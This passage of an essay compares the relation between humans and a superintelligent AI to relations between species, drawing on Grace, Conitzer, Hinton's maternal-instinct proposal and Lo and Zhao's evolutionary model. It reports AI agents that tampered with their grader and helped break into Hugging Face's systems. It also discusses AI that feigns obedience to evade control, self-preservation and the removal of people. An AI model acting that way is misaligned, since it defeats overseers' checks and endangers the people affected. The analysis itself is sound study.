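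Pierucci and colleagues use an argument about infinite sets to support the possibility that a model could make distinctions no human language can describe. Every description in a human language is a finite string of symbols, and one could in principle list all such strings, starting with the shortest. If a model had infinitely many possible internal states, no list could cover every way of dividing them into two groups, so some divisions would have no description. This is correct but doesn't establish much, because most ways of dividing the whole numbers into two groups have no finite description either, and arithmetic is still comprehensible. The more important question is whether trained models use any such distinctions, which Pierucci and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

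How much people can understand of an AI depends on what they already know, as an example in Park's essay shows. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. When they analysed the network, they found that it turned numbers into rotations around a circle, using the mathematics of Fourier transforms. They could decode it only because they recognised this mathematics. To someone in the eighteenth century, before Joseph Fourier's work, the same network might have seemed to use a distinction with no human name, even though people were capable of understanding it. Finding a xeno-representation today would therefore not establish cognitive closure, because people might later develop the concept they lacked.

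### How far this evidence reaches

Perhaps none of these systems is nearly as far above people as the species analogy supposes. AlphaZero is superhuman only at a few board games, and the mathematical proofs seem to consist largely of methods people had already developed. People may be able to learn from these systems and still be unable to learn from a superintelligence, just as a chimpanzee may be able to learn a trick from a slightly cleverer chimpanzee but not engineering from an engineer.

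Chess and mathematics are also unusually easy settings for understanding a stronger mind, because the rules are fixed, everyone agrees on what counts as success, and people can study a proof for as long as they need. A company or an army using AI has to respond to events before anyone has worked out what the system is doing.

Even in mathematics, people may not have time to understand AI's results. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and Aaronson wonders when, if ever, experts will be able to digest everything that AI now produces. If each of 300 proofs took four experts three weeks, the total would be 3,600 weeks of expert time, or nearly 70 years. AI can speed this up, as it did for Blanc and Rubinstein, but Tao calls its record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed". The more people depend on AI for explanations, the more they need a way to check them.

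If experts still couldn't explain a result after years of work, even with shorter versions and AI tutors, that would be much better evidence of a limit to what people can understand than anything so far. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could turn out to be such a case, but it is only two weeks old, and mathematicians have often needed years to understand a difficult proof by another person.

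## What changes when the weaker party builds the stronger one and can talk to it

Mathematicians who can't follow an AI's proof can ask the AI for a shorter one. Animals can't make requests like that of people, and they had no say in what people came to want. Humans could make such requests of a superintelligence, would have had some say in what it wants, and could examine it before relying on it.

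### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect the worst from a superintelligence sometimes say that it would no more bargain with us than we trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they are wrong to assume that ants have nothing to offer, or that people could simply take it. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue to cracks that no hand can reach or chase other insects off crops, and nobody can force them to do this work.

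Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to make the job more attractive than foraging. To estimate how much ants can clear, she uses a colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial) in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so a colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day. That would pay an American cleaner for less than nine minutes.

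These figures are rough and not quite consistent. A million ants that eat 2 kilograms a day would finish the bandicoot in less than a day. If the meat ants ate only 70 grams a day, there were about 35,000 of them, and sugar for that many costs roughly ten cents a day. Grace has therefore probably overestimated the price, and a lower price strengthens her case. Few cafeterias would want even 35,000 ants, but she thinks ants would be better suited to working in pipes and on the outsides of skyscrapers.

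According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or offer something in return. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply. She argues that a deal needs very few shared ideas, in response to the possible objection that a superintelligence's ideas would be too far above ours for any real conversation. If people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. Honeyguides, the birds that lead African honey hunters to bees' nests, support her argument, since the birds and hunters cooperate using little more than a few calls.

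Grace concedes that people may not stay useful. Ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI may in time do everything people can. People would then have less to offer AI than ants could offer people. She doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and suggests people might keep some niche uses for a while. But they would need to earn enough to live on. Three dollars a day can support a million ants but not a person in most cities. An AI would have no reason to pay someone more for a job than it costs to run a machine that does it equally well.

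Communication also makes threats possible. One of Grace's examples of a useful message to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you", which is a threat. People have forced other people to work for thousands of years, which was possible because their victims understood orders. A clever speaker may not need threats, since people, unlike ants, can also be persuaded with words. According to the columnist Marie Boran (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested that a superintelligence could control people as an adult controls a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets.

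### Choosing what the stronger party wants

Gorillas had no influence over human goals, but people can influence an AI system's goals by training it. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and developers then adjust it by rewarding the answers they prefer. To predict how a quarrel between neighbours will continue, the model has to learn a lot about what people resent and consider fair. A superintelligence that grew out of such a system would know far more about what people want than loggers know about what gorillas want.

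Developers can also choose what the model is trained on. At an event in New York in 2026, Hinton asked whether anyone would use the diaries of serial killers to teach a child to read (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

Still, an AI can understand what people want without serving it, as a swindler does with his victims. Training rewards whatever scores well, which isn't always what the developers intended. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 test of AI abilities at OpenAI, citing the company's own report among other accounts. Roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

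OpenAI can study what went wrong and change how it trains the next system, whereas gorillas have no such influence over loggers. But punishing bad behaviour more severely won't necessarily work. In a mathematical model of how AI might evolve alongside people, Lo and Zhao find that penalties have to be strong enough that an AI doesn't benefit from selfish behaviour, but not so strong that it does better by looking obedient or evading control. The upper limit exists because inspectors make mistakes, so an AI can gain by merely looking obedient.

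The closest animal parallel to humans building a superintelligence is dog breeding, although in that case the stronger party designed the weaker one. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and some dogs still bite people.

### Examining an AI

People can test an AI before they rely on it. Voudouris and colleagues recommend doing so with methods from the study of animal minds, because both fields test subjects that differ greatly from humans. For example, language models have often done badly at adding large numbers, partly because they read text in chunks called tokens, which can hold several digits. If a model receives 1234567 as 123, 456, 7 and 89012 as 890, 12, the chunks don't line up by place value, so the sum is much harder than it looks on paper. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did far better, so the earlier errors didn't show that they couldn't do arithmetic.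 The dogs that followed the container instead of the reward had also failed because the test didn't suit them.

An AI is in some ways a much better experimental subject than an animal. In the experiment with the stick and the curtain, all eight crows met the conditions in the same order, and nobody could erase a crow's memory to try another order. Researchers can restart an AI from exactly the same state and test each order a thousand times. They can also change one part of a network and see how the AI's behavior changes, as they did with the pattern of activity behind refusals.

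Unlike crows, language models are trained on text that can include descriptions of the tests researchers give them. Psychologists have described the standard false-belief test so often that a model might pass it from memory, so researchers need unpublished versions. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it does not always reflect what a model actually does.

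### Humans who work for ants

Even an AI that followed instructions perfectly would be useful only if people knew what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem by imagining that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He uses seven short memoirs by the servants to examine what kind of service would count as a success by the ants' own standards, leaving aside how the ants managed this and whether it is fair to the humans.

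In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. These servants are much stronger than the ants and give them the help they would have asked for. But the humans never study anything beyond these tasks. When a disease kills many of the ants, the humans don't know what to do, and it doesn't trouble them much.

In the second scenario, humans may act as they see fit. Because they get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, they cover much of the land with anteater farms so that they can release the animals beside ant colonies and spear them. Occasionally an anteater eats a great many ants before it is speared. The humans who serve the ants are no longer limited to simple tasks, but the ants would have been better off without them. People can at least foresee the standard story of a badly instructed AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Conitzer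 points out that ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, or understood one afterwards.

The third arrangement prevents such schemes. The humans may study the world in their spare time, but they may help the ants only in the old ways, rather like an AI trained on demonstrations of what to do. The humans soon identify the fungus that is killing the ants but do nothing about it. As the colonies collapse, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time to study.

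In the fourth, humans may pass on what they learn but may not intervene. This rules out harmful interventions, and the ants learn where food and predators are. Some die anyway, because knowing where a predator is doesn't always help an ant escape. Nobody can explain infection to an ant, so the fungus spreads as before. Some researchers have proposed building AI that only answers questions, and Conitzer thinks such an AI might similarly be much less helpful than it could have been.

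In the fifth memoir, humans may act on their theories only in ways that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug, because that is too far beyond what an ant could understand. They save some ants but still lose many colonies. Conitzer suspects that the humans might also cheat by steering ants towards anteaters in order to kill the anteaters at the last moment.

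In the sixth, humans may do anything except alter what is sacred, above all the Ant Hill. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy, guard against new diseases and start to intervene against meteorites and volcanoes. The ants are safer than ever without knowing it. They might have liked to leave the Earth, but they never can, because a colony elsewhere would need a slightly different hill. Conitzer also worries about the whole universe serving one species on one planet.

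In the seventh memoir, a spaceship engineer describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. After some controversy, the Council has decided that they would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop faster. This arrangement rules out no opportunity in advance. But the Council's question may have no answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different animal. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants rather than theirs.

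Conitzer finds none of the seven completely satisfactory, and suspects that many researchers who talk about aligning superintelligence have a lesser AI in mind. They may be picturing a system only a little beyond the most talented people, or one far ahead of us in engineering but not in everything. It might instead be a shallow imitator of people that is dangerous because of its speed and numbers, an AI that could build something more powerful than itself, or one that is vastly more intelligent than us but has no idea what it is like to be human. Conitzer considers an AI that is far superior to us in a few abilities more realistic than one that stops just above the human level. He thinks work on these lesser systems is important and may prevent disasters, but he objects to presenting it as a solution for an AI that is to us as we are to ants.

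Conitzer argues that to align an AI of that kind, people would have to tackle some of the hardest problems in philosophy, such as whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might be better than people at discovering them, and might then act on them in ways people wouldn't like. In a footnote, he asks whether we would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

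### Whether people could learn what ants cannot

In Conitzer's memoirs, the fungus defeats the ants because no ant will ever understand infection. People were once almost as helpless against plague, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Alexandre Yersin, whose brain was much like the victims', identified the bacterium in 1894. A visitor who knew about germs could presumably have taught a medieval doctor enough to save lives. If people can go on learning for a long time, even if they aren't the universal explainers David Deutsch believes they are, an AI that only answers questions could do far more for them than the humans could do for the ants.

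Conitzer finds it plausible that language and culture will take human understanding further, but thinks something important may always lie beyond it. As evidence, he mentions that people lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics, but Vlerick and Boudry point out that physicists use the theory very successfully anyway.

Approving a plan doesn't require an intuitive understanding of it either. Patients take medicines that no one can fully explain, because trials have shown that they work. Unlike ants, people can also give orders in words general enough to cover things they haven't thought of. They can tell an AI to warn them of any danger, or to do nothing it couldn't later undo, though it might apply such an order in ways they didn't expect.

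However, Conitzer's problem remains because learning takes time. Suppose an epidemic will peak in three months, and an AI has a treatment that doctors would need two years to test and understand. Until they understand it, the doctors are effectively in the position of the ants, and they must either let the AI go ahead or watch people die whom it could have saved.

Learning also changes what people want. Someone who came to understand everything the AI does might no longer share the wishes of the person who instructed it. People accept this in children, who grow up to want things they couldn't have imagined at four. But teachers influence what their pupils come to want, and here the teacher would be the AI whose plans the pupils have to judge.

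So Conitzer's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. If human concepts can grow, the limits he describes are more like a delay than a permanent barrier, and people could recognise the equivalent of an anteater farm after the AI had built it. Whether they could still close it would depend on how much power they had kept.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Gorillas show only one way a weaker species can live alongside a stronger one. Some species help each other (mutualism), others avoid each other, and most hardly affect each other.

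In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and generally leave the young ones alone, although these would be easy prey. In 2015, Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of their attempts among the monkeys and 25% away from them. A wolf that ate a young monkey would risk losing a much better hunting ground. The benefit to the monkeys is less clear, though the wolves may deter other predators.

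An arrangement like this lasts only while the stronger party has no better option. The horses in Samuel Butler's comparison were safe because their owners needed them. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars replaced them.

Lo and Zhao use their model to work out when needing people would lead machines to treat them kindly. AI systems of the same family share software and hardware, so a single failure can disable all of them. People then restore some of them, and prefer those that have been helpful. For the family, helping people is therefore a kind of insurance, which costs something in normal times and pays out after a failure. If people offer no other reward, the share of the family's systems that natural selection favours using to help people is

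f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 as 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each round of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability s, which must be more than a half, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The last quantity, h, is the family's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it.

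Suppose that failures happen in 2% of rounds and helping uses 5% of a system's resources. If people never restore the wrong systems and the family can't restore itself at all, 40% of its systems help people. The share falls to about 20% when the family's capacity to restore itself reaches a fifth of people's capacity to restore it, and to zero at about 41%. Helping people could therefore stop benefiting an AI before it became fully independent of them. Mistakes by people can also bring the share to zero, which happens whenever s is below about 0.78, even if the family can't restore itself.

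Judging which systems deserve help also takes effort, while everybody shares the benefit, so people have a reason to leave the work to others. In the model, dependence does keep AI from driving humans to extinction, because AI that can't restore itself shrinks when the human population does. But nobody has measured these quantities for real systems, and an AI that planned ahead might behave differently than it would under natural selection alone.

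Avoidance is stable when staying away takes less effort than a conflict would. Swimmers keep clear of jellyfish, and nobody tries to wipe jellyfish out. An AI's greater abilities would make it easier to avoid people but also easier to get rid of them, so we can't predict from those abilities alone which it would choose. How far ahead it planned might matter more. If avoiding people took 1 unit of effort a year and removing them took 100 units once, avoidance would take less effort over any period shorter than a century. Someone on a two-week holiday has no reason to clear the sea of jellyfish, but an AI that expected to run for a thousand years might find that removing people would take less effort than avoiding them.

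Indifference is the most common relation, since people never think about most species. But people leave many of them alone because they want nothing from those species' habitats, so a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily ignore us. Indifference can also do harm, as it did to the mayflies that laid their eggs on asphalt. An AI that ran on computers would need electricity, metals and land, which people need too. Its indifference would be much safer for us if it could get them elsewhere.

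### The infant and the mother

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed a mother and her baby as another model for the relation between AI and people. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that any capable AI agent will try to stay alive and gain more control, so people shouldn't count on dominating it. He said developers should instead give it something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The baby can neither pay its mother nor threaten her, so her care doesn't depend on its being useful. In Bostrom's fable, the sparrows could have safely adopted an owl that had such an instinct towards them.

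However, "control" is too strong a word for a baby's influence over its mother. A baby can get her out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, and she will have it vaccinated even if it screams.

Maternal care has lasted among mammals because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) traces human morality to the gradual extension of this care from offspring to mates, relatives and whole groups. Biologists express part of this as Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost. For a mother and her child, the relatedness is one half.

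Lo and Zhao find that although AI shares no genes with people, the accuracy with which people reward helpful systems can play the same part as relatedness. If people reward 75% of helpful systems and 25% of the others, the difference is one half, the same as the relatedness of a mother and child. Selection then favours complete helpfulness as long as the reward is worth at least twice what a system gives up by helping. Unlike a mother, who keeps feeding her baby when nobody rewards her for it, these systems would have no reason to keep helping once the rewards stopped.

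Hinton thinks that most AI "mothers" would choose to keep the instinct because "they don't want us to die". This is reasonable as far as it goes. If someone offered a mother a pill that would make her stop loving her child, she would refuse it, because she loves the child now. But developers would first have to create the instinct, and "most" leaves some systems that might drop it. If each of 500 systems independently had a 1% chance of losing the instinct, the chance that at least one of them would lose it is

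1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

People would then depend on the other systems to protect them. In October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether a disposition to protect people could last in a system that can change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies a small part of this problem in a simulated world. The AI starts as the child, and another network acts as its mother. The child can earn a reward by doing its own task or bring water to someone who is thirsty, but the water is sometimes poisoned. The mother stops harmful actions while the child learns to score each action's acceptability from 0 to 1. After the mother is gone, a veto blocks every action that scores below one half, unless nothing better is available. In one experiment, networks with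 this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

The veto works however large the child's own reward becomes, provided that the veto's scores are right. Multiplying the reward by the score would fail once the reward was large enough. Suppose that fetching water for a thirsty person scores 1 and has a reward of 3, while ignoring the person to do the child's own task scores 0.2. The child would ignore the person if its own task had a reward above 15, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. But the child in these experiments had no way to remove the veto, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would choose to keep the veto if it could. Hinton's argument requires that a system able to rewrite itself would make that choice.

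Permanence could also be a drawback. Hinton prefers mothers to assistants because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. Boran replies that people need governance and accountability from AI rather than a dated view of motherhood. Her reply is strongest if the developers get the instinct slightly wrong, because people would then be stuck with a guardian they couldn't dismiss. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses another danger, that an AI could spoil people until they became passive. A mother who still made every decision for her thirty-year-old son could do him similar harm. According to the paper, good caregiving helps people become able to care for others and take part in life themselves.

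Lichtenberg reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the idea that language models are beings and calls them "interactive fiction". If Marcus is right, an AI mother would feel nothing for us, and the comparison to a mother would be misleading. But a system without feelings could still protect people if it reliably behaved in the right way.

Hinton is more worried about who will build these systems. He expects that companies racing to make the smartest possible AI will produce systems that "aren't nice beings towards us", and would rather see developers try many different ways of making better ones. He says hardly anyone is putting much effort into this. Unlike a mammal that neglected its young and so left fewer descendants, a company that neglects this work may benefit by getting its product to market sooner.
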